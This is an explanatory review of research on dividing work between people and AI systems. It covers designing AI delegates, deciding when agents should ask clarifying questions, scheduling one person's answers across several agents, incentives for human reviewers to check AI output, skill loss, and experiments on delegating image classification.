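Dividing cases is difficult because the person cannot tell some of them apart. Greenwood and colleagues describe each case by a list of yes-or-no features, and the person and the machine can each observe some of them. A human category is a set of cases that match on every feature the person can observe, and a machine category is a set that match on every feature the machine can observe. The person must either delegate every case in a human category or take the same action in all of them. The machine must take the same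 action throughout a machine category. The results also apply when people group cases for convenience, for example because telling them apart takes too much effort.

One of their examples is a shopping agent that has to decide the highest price worth paying for an item. The customer knows how urgently they need it, and the agent has data on the market. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen price and the right one.

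Their small numerical example has four human categories (C1 to C4) and four machine categories (K1 to K4), which make 16 equally likely cases. The correct actions are:

| | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person sees only the row, so their best choice is the row's average. In rows C1, C2 and C4 this is 12, with an average loss of 272. In row C3 it is 40, with no loss. The machine receives only the column. If the designer ignores the person, the machine's best choices are the column averages of 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its average loss is then 70 in C1 and C4, 78 in C2 and 590 in C3, so the person delegates in every row except C3.

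The machine therefore never handles C3, yet the 40s in that row have pulled up its choices for all the other rows. If the designer leaves C3 out of the averages, the choices become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. The person still delegates the same three categories, and the results are much better:

| | Average loss, machine handles everything | Average loss, person keeps C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best standalone machine | 202 | 54.5 |
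| Best delegate | 268 | 5.3 |

When it handles all 16 cases alone, the best delegate has an average loss of 204, which is worse than the person's. But it works far better than the other machine when the cases are divided with the person, so a developer who chose between the machines by testing each on all 16 cases would pick the wrong one.

### Why the gap has no limit

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can outperform the best standalone machine by any amount. Their proof uses only two human and two machine categories. The correct actions are 0 and 1 in C1, and 0 and N in C2, where N is large.

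The best standalone machine chooses 0 in the first column and (N + 1)/2 in the second, which is far from both 1 and N. The person also does badly on C2, because they have to choose N/2 for both of its cases. With this machine, the loss therefore grows with the square of N, whether the machine or the person handles C2. But a delegate designed only for C2 can choose 0 and N, with no loss. The person keeps C1 and chooses 0.5, so the average loss is 0.125 for any N. With the standalone machine, the average loss is 1.125 when N is 5 and about 625 when N is 101.

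The machine does so well because the person's choice of which cases to delegate supplies the missing information. The machine cannot distinguish C1 from C2, but if the person delegates only C2, every case it receives comes from C2.

### Why the best delegate is hard to find

Once the designer knows which human categories the machine will handle, the machine's best action in each of its own categories is the average of the correct actions over those human categories. Choosing the human categories is harder. Each one can be included or left out, so there are 16 possible sets with four categories and more than a million with 20.

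The designer cannot judge the categories one at a time, because including one changes the machine's actions in all the others. In the four-by-four example, a machine built only for C3 would handle it perfectly, but adding C3 to the other three categories raises the average loss from 5.3 to 202.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every instance in time polynomial in the number of possible cases. The problem is easy when the person's observations are independent of the machine's and the correct action is the sum of two parts, one depending on what the person observes and the other on what the machine observes. The designer can then sort the human categories by their part of the sum and consider only groups of adjacent categories. The problem is also manageable if either side observes only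 a few features that the other does not.

A more practical approach is to release a machine, see which cases people delegate, redesign it for those cases and repeat. This finds the best delegate at the first redesign in the four-by-four example, but it can settle on a poor one in other problems. Greenwood and colleagues give an example in which the process ends with a machine for C1 and C3, although the best delegate handles only C4 and takes nearly opposite actions. In their simulations with linear problems and independent features, the final design was usually close to the best when there were many features.

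Suppose a company instead wants people to use its product as much as possible. When N is 5 in the two-by-two example, it can design a machine to which the person would delegate both categories, but the average loss is then at least 2.8, compared with 1.125 for the standalone machine and 0.125 for the best delegate.

Greenwood and colleagues assume that the person knows who does better in each category and ignores effort when delegating. In the four-by-four example, someone who wanted to save effort might also hand over C3. The best delegate would do badly there, with an average loss of 1,049 compared with 590 for the standalone machine. The best delegate is still the better design unless the person hands over C3 more than about 43% of the time.

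## When an AI agent should interrupt a person

Under a deferral rule, a person takes over the whole case, but an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself) often needs only one fact. If a manager tells an agent to choose a supplier but forgets to say how soon the goods must arrive, the agent can guess the deadline, search earlier orders for it, ask the manager, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating what each supplier would charge.

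### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described an early version of this choice. His program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not. Suppose these values are:

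| | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

The expected value is 0.2 + 0.8p for acting, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking and 1 − p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when p is below 18%, asking is best between 18% and 86%, and acting is best above 86%. If the program couldn't ask, doing nothing would be best below 44% and acting would be best above it.

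The thresholds depend on how busy the user is. For someone concentrating on other work, an unwanted appointment might be worth 0 and an unwanted question 0.5. LookOut should then ask only when p is between 36% and 83%. Horvitz also found that the longer a message was, the more time people spent on it before they wanted help, so LookOut waited before offering it.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz's method takes the value of asking as given. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it from what the agent would do after each possible answer. The value of a question q is

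Σ_y P(y) × (value of the best action after answer y) − (value of the best action now),

where P(y) is the probability of answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that value is greater than c, the cognitive cost of a question to the user. If the cheapest supplier is also the fastest, every answer about delivery times leads to the same choice, so the question is worth nothing however uncertain the agent is.

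As in the basic rule, the stakes also matter. A question worth interrupting a person for before a medical diagnosis may not be worth it in a guessing game.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of observations. Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so their agent can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

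They tested the rule on several tasks, including a game of 20 Questions in which correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned ten times as many points as correctly guessing an animal. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative tuned to that penalty. At a penalty of 0.10, the rule scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. The rule is meant to ask a question only when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty, so on average it should not do worse than asking nothing. The model therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

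*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that fill in the details of software commands. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex. When several interpretations are possible, a question's value is how much it is expected to raise the probability of the most likely one. If a booking could be at either of two restaurants on either of two days, and all four combinations are equally likely, each has a probability of 25%. Asking which restaurant leaves two combinations at 50% each, so the question's value is 0.25.

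On ambiguous requests, their agent asked fewer questions than a standard agent (1.39 per task against 2.68) and made more of the correct tool calls (60% against 43%). But its formula penalizes only repeat questions about the same detail and doesn't account for how busy the user is. Even when the request contained everything it needed, the agent asked an average of 1.08 questions.

### Guessing and accepting corrections

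Guessing may be better than asking if the user can easily correct a wrong guess, because the user then has to respond only when the guess is wrong. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what the user wants, success is worth 1, and asking a question that would settle the matter subtracts 0.10. If the agent's action is final, guessing is worth 0.70 on average and asking is worth 0.90. If the user can correct a wrong guess, and doing so subtracts 0.15, guessing is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.955, which is better than asking.

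This assumes that the user notices mistakes without effort. If checking the result takes effort equivalent to 0.06, guessing is worth 0.895 and the agent should ask instead.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares the two options in this way, though without a separate penalty for checking. In one test, where the simulated user could correct the agent, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than agents using other methods. Giving a model more time to reason was no substitute for this method. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning on its answer instead.

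Corrections also become less useful as more work depends on the guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding one detail of a task and supplying it partway through. In one set of tasks, the missing detail was the goal. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time. The success rate fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through, about the same as the 40% rate for agents that never learned it.

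When the missing detail was a data source, the rate was 46% for agents that learned it at the first point, 36% for those that learned it 30% or 50% of the way through, and 25% for those that learned it at 90%. Agents that never learned it did better than those that learned it at 90%, with a rate of 33%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this kind of answer stays useful until about halfway, but in these results most of the benefit was gone by 30%.

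Agents free to choose when to ask often asked late. Three models each ran 100 sessions on a set of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Several agents and one person

So far, each question has had a fixed cost. But when one person oversees several agents, as users of coding agents often do, a question also delays the answers to other agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact. In each period, it can either search for the fact or do a unit of other work. It can also submit a question and keep working or searching while it waits. If it finds the fact before the person answers, it withdraws the question. The person is available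 in each period with probability *a* and answers one question at a time.

The aim is to minimise the total of four costs:

- Delay costs w for every period in which a task is unfinished. Urgent tasks have a higher w.
- Each search costs c.
- Each notification costs κ, for interrupting the person with a question.
- Each answer costs η, for the person's time.

A question that the agent withdraws before the person answers it therefore costs κ but not η.

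The agent doesn't know whether the fact is in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is, and α the probability that one search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The denominator is the probability of k failures in a row, which happens if the fact is missing or if every search fails to find it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance falls to 0.21, 0.14 and 0.08, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact is missing.

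### When to ask and when to stop searching

Take a single agent that has finished its other work. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The agent submits its question at the first. If the person is unavailable, it may then keep searching until it reaches the second, which is the point where

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

no longer holds. A successful search saves the person's answer, which costs η, and an average wait of 1/a periods, each costing w.

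If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a success saves 3 units. With the probabilities above, searching is worthwhile until five attempts have failed. This second threshold doesn't depend on κ, because the agent has already sent the notification. The first threshold rises with κ, so the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5, after one failure if κ is 3, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because finding the fact would still avoid a very disruptive interruption.

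### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, since it can keep busy. But an answer can arrive while the agent is working, whereas a search takes time away from the work. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, a is 0.5, and one search is enough to show whether the fact is in the records, which has a probability of 0.5. The expected total costs are:

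| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work makes asking first the better choice and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The saving here is only 0.05, but the pattern is common. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

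### Why ranking the questions separately fails

A simple system could give each question a score based on its own task and have the person answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues show that no such score is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search settles whether the records contain the fact:

- Task A is urgent (w = 4), and its fact is probably in the records (p = 0.75).
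- Task B is less urgent (w = 1), and its fact is probably not there (p = 0.10).
- Task C is the least urgent (w = 0.5), and only the person can supply its fact.

| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Once C is waiting too, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. It is then better to answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone cannot produce both orderings.

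### Pricing the delay between pairs of tasks

Finding the best policy for many tasks is impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. If V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i with a person to itself, and V_ij is the lowest cost of tasks i and j sharing one person, then the price of sharing is

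Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

Suppose a person is available half the time, and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period each need only an answer from them. The person should answer the more urgent task first. The other task then waits an average of two extra periods, which adds a delay cost of 2.

The pairwise policy estimates the cost of any situation by adding up the V_i for all the tasks and the Δ_ij for all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. It is optimal when at most two facts are still missing. When no search can succeed, so that every fact must come from the person, its cost is at most twice the optimum. When searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee. They have a bound for individual cases, but checking it fully takes about as much computation as finding the optimal policy.

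### How well the policy does

In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of finishing other work, searching once and then asking.

Most of that saving comes from weighing each agent's options properly. A policy that did this but ignored the delay to other agents was only 1.24% above the optimum. The pairwise prices, which account for that delay, matter more when many agents share one person. In simulations, they reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and by 12.1% with 48, mainly because agents searched more and asked less.

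Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, which a scripted "person" supplied on request. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the policy without the prices. No agent had reason to search for its own benefit alone, because a search cost 1.5 units and had only a 24% chance of success. Under the pairwise policy, the agents still made 3.6 searches per group of four tasks, because each success also freed the person for the other agents.

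The results varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, but the model predicts a similar average saving of 9.4%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the policy saved nothing over always asking.

### Wrong answers and unknown costs

Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers and the facts found in records are always correct. Their case study doesn't test this, since the script gave true answers and the documents let the agents recognise every successful search. Real records can be out of date. In the earlier example, a successful search saved 3 units. If 10% of the facts found were wrong and acting on a wrong one led to a loss of 20 units, the average saving would fall to 1, and a waiting agent should stop after three failed searches instead of five. The model also leaves out guessing, which can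 be the best choice when corrections take little effort.

The policy also requires estimates of p, α and a. In tests on 144 four-task cases, errors in these estimates increased the average gap to the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, although the worst single case was 10.3% above the optimum. When the system underestimated the person's availability, the policy without pairwise prices did better.

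Those tests didn't include errors in κ and η, the costs to the person, which may be harder to estimate. Drew and colleagues' experiment with radiologists suggests that some interruptions are more disruptive than others. People often check on their agents in sessions and answer several questions at once. Several questions might then cause only one interruption, and agents would do better to have them ready before the session starts.

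## How delegating now changes later decisions

To apply the basic rule, people need to know how accurate the algorithm is and how well they would do without it. Delegating affects which of the algorithm's mistakes they discover and how much practice they get, so a choice that makes sense today can leave them less informed or less skilled next year.

### Never finding out which is better

A doctor who orders a biopsy soon learns whether the patient has cancer, but a doctor who sends the patient home may never find out. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model what a doctor can learn about a machine from such one-sided evidence. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who believes with probability b that it is better. When a biopsy reveals the truth, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the machine is better, b/(1 − b), by

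P(machine's reading | truth, if better) / P(machine's reading | truth, if worse).

Without a biopsy, the doctor leaves b unchanged.

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The doctor reads 80% of cases correctly, a better machine 90% and a worse one 70%, whether or not the patient has cancer. The doctor then follows the machine when b is above 0.5 and their own judgement when it is below. Each correct reading by the machine multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each wrong one by 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If the machine is in fact better and b starts at 0.60, five biopsies might go as follows:

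| Biopsy | Whose reading decided | Machine's reading | Result | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine's | Cancer | Cancer | 0.66 |
| 2 | Machine's | Cancer | Healthy | 0.39 |
| 3 | Doctor's | Healthy | Healthy | 0.45 |
| 4 | Doctor's | Healthy | Healthy | 0.52 |
| 5 | Machine's | Cancer | Healthy | 0.26 |

Among 100 patients, the better machine correctly flags nine with cancer and wrongly flags nine without. It also correctly clears 81, but a doctor who follows it never learns that those readings were correct. One visible error outweighs four correct readings, so b tends to fall. Once the doctor stops following the machine, she biopsies some patients it would have cleared. The results reveal its correct readings, and b rises again.

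*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* says the doctor "hesitates forever". With these numbers, the doctor follows the machine for only 28% of patients in the long run and is right 83% of the time instead of 90%. The doctor would reliably learn that the machine is better only if more than 33% of patients had cancer. If more than 65% did, and the doctor's cut-off for a biopsy rose to match, the doctor could end up permanently following a worse machine, because the cancers it missed would stay hidden.

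ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out that people who keep overriding an algorithm do not necessarily mistrust machines. To an observer, though, their behavior looks like the algorithm aversion in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. Mistrust does make things worse. In the example, a doctor who gives the machine's errors more than about twice the weight they deserve eventually rejects the better machine for good.

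The result depends on the doctor learning nothing from patients who have no biopsy. A worse machine would flag 34 patients in 100 and the better one flags 18, so the doctor could tell which one it is by counting flags. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who fully uses this evidence ends up with the right belief. In this example, giving unverified cases 43% of their proper weight is enough, provided the doctor knows how often each type of machine raises a flag. An experiment could test the assumption by telling some supervisors what happened to every patient and others only the biopsy results. If the model is right, only the second group should keep changing their minds.

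Learning the true diagnosis in every case also solves the problem, but doing so through biopsies is costly. In the example, the doctor would have to order them for about 40% of the patients the machine clears, which is more than 30 extra biopsies per 100 patients, and nearly all would find nothing. Testing the machine on past patients whose diagnosis is known costs far less, and about 36 of them would raise b from 0.60 to 0.99 on average. The hospital would then have to treat the decision as settled, because if the doctor went back to learning from biopsies alone, b would return to 0.5 after about 60 patients.

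### Paying people to look for rare errors

Someone who knows exactly how good an AI is may still stop checking it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the "human-AI contracting paradox", in which an employer has to pay workers more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose the employer can't see whether a reviewer checks a document, and pays R if the document turns out to be right. The AI makes an error with probability ε. Checking costs the reviewer c in effort and finds an error, if there is one, with probability φ. The reviewer expects (1 − ε)R without checking and (1 − ε + εφ)R − c with it, so checking is worthwhile only if

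R ≥ c/(εφ).

If checking takes $1 of effort and finds 80% of errors, the required pay is:

| AI's error rate | Pay for each correct document | Average pay per document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12.25 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $24.75 |
| 2% | $62.50 | $62.25 |
| 1% | $125.00 | $124.75 |

Pay rises tenfold from the first row to the last for the same work. At an error rate of 1%, checking is worth the reviewer's effort if an error costs the employer more than $125. But the employer has to pay so much for checking that buying it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $15,600. Between those amounts, a rational employer may put off adopting the AI, use it unsupervised, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

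Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that pay linked linearly to accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that under any payment rule based on accuracy alone, pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/ε, adjusted for how the reviewer values money. This second requirement is much weaker, since the logarithm only doubles when ε falls from 10% to 1%, while 1/ε grows tenfold.

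Their second proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who can change the rule as the AI improves can spend less by paying a bonus only for a flawless batch. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 100 documents has a 37% chance of being flawless if nobody checks it and an 82% chance if a reviewer checks every document. A $221 bonus then makes checking all 100 worthwhile for the reviewer and costs the employer an average of $1.81 a document. But a careful reviewer still loses the whole bonus 18% of the time, and the employer has to find out whether every document was right.

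The paradox also depends on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could pay a flat $1.25 a document and deduct $125 for each error, the reviewer would check everything for an average of $1 a document, but few people would accept such terms. The model also leaves out professional pride. An experimenter could test how much pride matters by holding pay constant, making errors rarer and seeing whether reviewers find a smaller share of them.

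To remedy this, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call sentinels. If the employer plants an error in a share ρ of documents and pays the reviewer a bonus B for each planted error corrected, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when ρφB ≥ c, whatever the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of documents, a bonus of $25 is enough, and it costs the employer an average of $1 a document.

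The employer also has to create the fake errors and remove any that the reviewer misses. When the AI's own error rate is 1%, about five in every six errors the reviewer meets will be fake. If reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, they can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reusing genuine mistakes from the AI's past, though the supply is limited. In their tests, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. But they assumed that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so the tests can't show whether real reviewers would.

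Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that fails predictably. If an AI has a 1% error rate and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the documents, the error rate in that tenth is 10% and nobody needs to check the rest. Average pay for 100 documents then falls from $12,475 to $122.50.

### Losing skill

So far, the person's own ability has stayed the same. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models a worker whose skill, k, depends on how much thinking they do unaided. The worker hands a share a of the demanding steps to an AI and spends an amount x on deliberate practice. "Cognitive debt", D, is the stock of work that the worker produced with AI and could not reproduce or correct alone. From one period to the next,

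k_next = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

D_next = (1 + r)D + d(a) − ωx.

Skill fades at rate δ, and both unaided work and practice rebuild it. Debt grows at rate r and with each step handed to the AI, and practice reduces it. Debt lowers output only when the AI fails or is given a problem beyond its abilities.

When the AI works, output is k·G(a), so skill multiplies the benefit of AI. When it fails, a less productive function, F(a), replaces G(a). If the worker puts the chance of failure at π, the best a satisfies

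k[(1 − π)G′(a) + πF′(a)] = β[μ_k·ℓ′(1 − a) + μ_D·d′(a)].

The left side is the extra output today from handing over slightly more. The right side is the later loss from reduced learning and new debt, where μ_k is the value of a unit of skill, μ_D is the harm from a unit of debt, and β is the weight the worker gives to the future. The worker hands over more if the AI is better or the worker is more skilled, and less if failure seems more likely, debt does more harm or the worker is more patient. The worker practices until the loss from a little more practice would equal its discounted future benefit.

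A worker with skill k produces k(1 + Q√a), where Q is the AI's quality and a is the share of steps handed to it. Suppose skill starts at 1 and fades by 10% a year, the chance of failure is zero, and the other terms are set so that when Q is 1 the worker hands over 25% of the steps, which keeps skill steady without practice. If Q doubles, the worker hands over 61% and output jumps from 1.5 to 2.56, but skill then starts to fall. If the worker weighs the future in the same way each year, skill settles at 0.76 and output at 1.75. The worker could have produced 2.02 indefinitely by handing over only 19%, but gave later years too little weight, despite judging the AI correctly.

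In this example, the worker's use of AI falls back from 61% to 43%, because a less skilled person gets less out of it. Skill loss would reinforce itself, as Meng describes, only if something else were added, such as a fixed output target. If an employer sees the early results and demands an output of 2.5 every year, the worker has to hand over 56% of the steps in the first year, then 65%, 76% and 94% in the next three. In the fifth year, the worker misses the target even after handing over every step.

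Years without a failure also encourage people to rely on AI. In Meng's model, each period without a failure lowers the perceived risk by a fixed proportion. At 10% a year, a perceived risk of 20% falls to 7% after ten years, while the debt that would make a failure serious keeps growing. This decline depends on people judging the risk only by past failures, much as the doctor learns only from biopsies. Meng acknowledges that someone who understood the whole process would not necessarily become more confident.

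A more surprising claim is that highly skilled people can end up less skilled than those who started behind, because they gain most from AI and so use it most. This is hard to accept as a general prediction, because two people with equal skill make the same choices in the model. If the gap between them closes gradually, they stay equal from then on. The order can reverse only if the more skilled person loses so much skill in a single period that they drop below the other without first being equal.

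Meng proposes a tax on AI use, partly because workers ignore how their choices affect society's ability to catch AI errors. The tax should rise with the ratio of debt to skill across the economy, which nobody currently measures. Meng also proposes compulsory exams without AI. Exams and practice take up working time. In the example, a worker who hands over 61% of the steps would have to learn as much from practice as from doing the extra 36% unaided to keep skill at 1. Practice is therefore worthwhile only if it teaches faster than ordinary work.

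The main assumption is that people lose skill when they delegate work. Meng cites experiments in which AI sped up writing and made consultants worse at problems beyond the AI's abilities, but these experiments measured performance over too short a time to test this assumption. A proper test would give AI to a random half of a workforce and repeatedly measure how well everyone performs without it. The colonoscopy evidence in a later section comes closer to such a test.

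### Whether preserving skill is enough

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures for such a test. One is the percentage by which the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two alone. If the person scores 70 alone, the AI 80 and the two together 84, the gain is 5%. Another is the yearly change in the person's score on tests with the AI switched off. If that score falls from 70 to 64 over two years, the change is −3 points a year, a loss that the joint score might not reveal.

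Their third measure, the AI's score divided by the joint score, is less useful. They treat a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced collaboration and 0.8 to 1 as domination by the AI. But if scores can't exceed 100, any team whose AI scores above 80 on its own counts as dominated, however much the person contributes.

In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, the person and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when using AI caused no loss of skill. They did so only after the researchers added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the AI-assisted result. Adding this term comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it reveals a disagreement with Meng, whose formula always multiplies the AI's contribution by the worker's skill. If Meng is right, every loss of skill reduces what people achieve with AI. If not, keeping people skilled may do little for joint results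 unless the way they work with the AI also changes. Measuring how much people of different ability gain from the same AI would help settle this.

### When everyone stops checking

Unchecked errors often harm people other than the person who delegated. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that delegation can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off.

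Suppose ten colleagues use AI to write entries for a shared database. Checking an entry takes its author 3 units of effort and saves each of the ten, including the author, a loss of 1 unit. Whatever the others do, each author is 2 units better off not checking. But if nobody checks, each person loses 10 units, whereas if everyone checks one entry, each spends only 3. The dilemma disappears if authors bear more than 3 units of the loss from their own unchecked entries.

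Hila also describes "lock-in", in which a way of working persists because it has become the norm. People keep delegating as long as the results seem good enough, and they copy those around them. This can differ from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that checking benefits the author by 1 unit plus 0.4 for each colleague who also checks, because an entry is more useful when those it relies on are correct. Checking isn't worthwhile if nobody else does it, because the benefit is only 1, but if all nine colleagues check, the benefit is 4.6 and everyone wants to continue.

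Hila's remedies are institutional norms and communication between users, and how long they must last depends on which problem the group has. If the problem is lock-in, a temporary campaign that gets more than five colleagues to check will lead the rest to check too. In a prisoner's dilemma, people stop checking as soon as enforcement ends. An organisation could find out which problem it has by making checks compulsory for a few months and seeing whether people keep checking afterwards.

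In the database example, auditing one entry in five would make checking worthwhile if the penalty for an unchecked entry were more than 10 units. If an audit takes as much effort as a check, auditing adds 0.6 units per entry, much less than the loss it prevents. But if the audits work, the auditors will rarely find anything wrong, and the employer will have to keep them vigilant too.

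## Experiments on who delegates well, and on trust

People who decide a case themselves when an algorithm would have done better may be mistaken about who is more accurate, may prefer to decide, or may find that using the algorithm takes more effort than it is worth. Information can correct a mistaken belief and an easier tool can reduce the effort, but a preference may not need a remedy. Experimenters can separate these explanations by controlling what people know and how much work delegating saves them.

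### People and an image classifier

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared delegating and deferring on the same task. In August 2018, they asked 449 online workers to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each photograph, the worker chose from ten categories and earned 5 cents for a correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, which got 77 of the 100 right.

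One group worked alone. Another could press a button to delegate any photograph to the AI. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the 5 cents whenever it was right.

In the third arrangement, the AI deferred to people on some photographs. It scored its best answer for each photograph, and the score works as an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If the score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI passed the photograph to a person. Otherwise it used its own answer. This is Chow's rule with the penalty for declining set to the average person's error rate.

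The workers in this group classified all 100 photographs. The researchers then simulated deferral for each worker, using the worker's answer where the AI's score fell below the threshold and the AI's answer otherwise.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could defer | 87.0% |
| Ceiling | 89.9% |

The ceiling counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. It implies that people were right on about 56% of the photographs the AI got wrong, so the two could do better together than either alone. Deferring captured 10 of the 12.9 points available. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

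Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by 2.3 points, too little to rule out chance. They would have done better by delegating everything.

### Why a good rule barely helped

A second experiment, with 453 workers, tested whether people lacked a good rule or were unwilling to follow one. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. Another was advised to keep a photograph only if their certainty was 4. In a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

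People followed the advice, delegating 34.2% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% in the group without it. The automatic rule delegated 33.5%. Accuracy was 74.8% without either, 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, but neither the advice nor the rule led to accuracy significantly different from the AI's alone.

The certainty ratings show why. Delegating a photograph helps if the person would have been wrong and the AI is right, and does harm in the opposite case. In the first experiment, the AI was right on about 64% of the photographs that people got wrong and 82% of those they got right. Applying these rates to the second experiment gives the average gain, in correct answers, from delegating one photograph:

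| Stated certainty | Person right | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | +0.29 |
| 2 | 52% | +0.21 |
| 3 | 68% | +0.08 |
| 4 | 87% | −0.07 |

A worker at certainty 3 is right two times in three, so delegating replaces about two correct answers for every wrong one. The AI also gets some of the wrong ones wrong, because photographs that are hard for people tend to be hard for it. The 13% of fully confident answers that are wrong are never delegated. Someone who knew which answers were wrong would gain 0.64 from each photograph delegated, but the automatic rule gained only about 0.13 from each extra one.

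Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge. On the 59 easier photographs, people's certainty rose with the share who got them right, but on the 41 harder ones it hardly changed. A photograph that only 20% of people got right received an average certainty of about 2.8, almost the same as one that 70% got right.

People judged their own accuracy poorly, but they had some sense of it, since they were right twice as often at certainty 4 as at certainty 1. Averages for each photograph also cannot show whether someone who knows dog breeds is aware of knowing them. Still, the AI's scores were a better guide to its own accuracy. They averaged 76.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy, and distinguished finer degrees of certainty than a four-point scale can.

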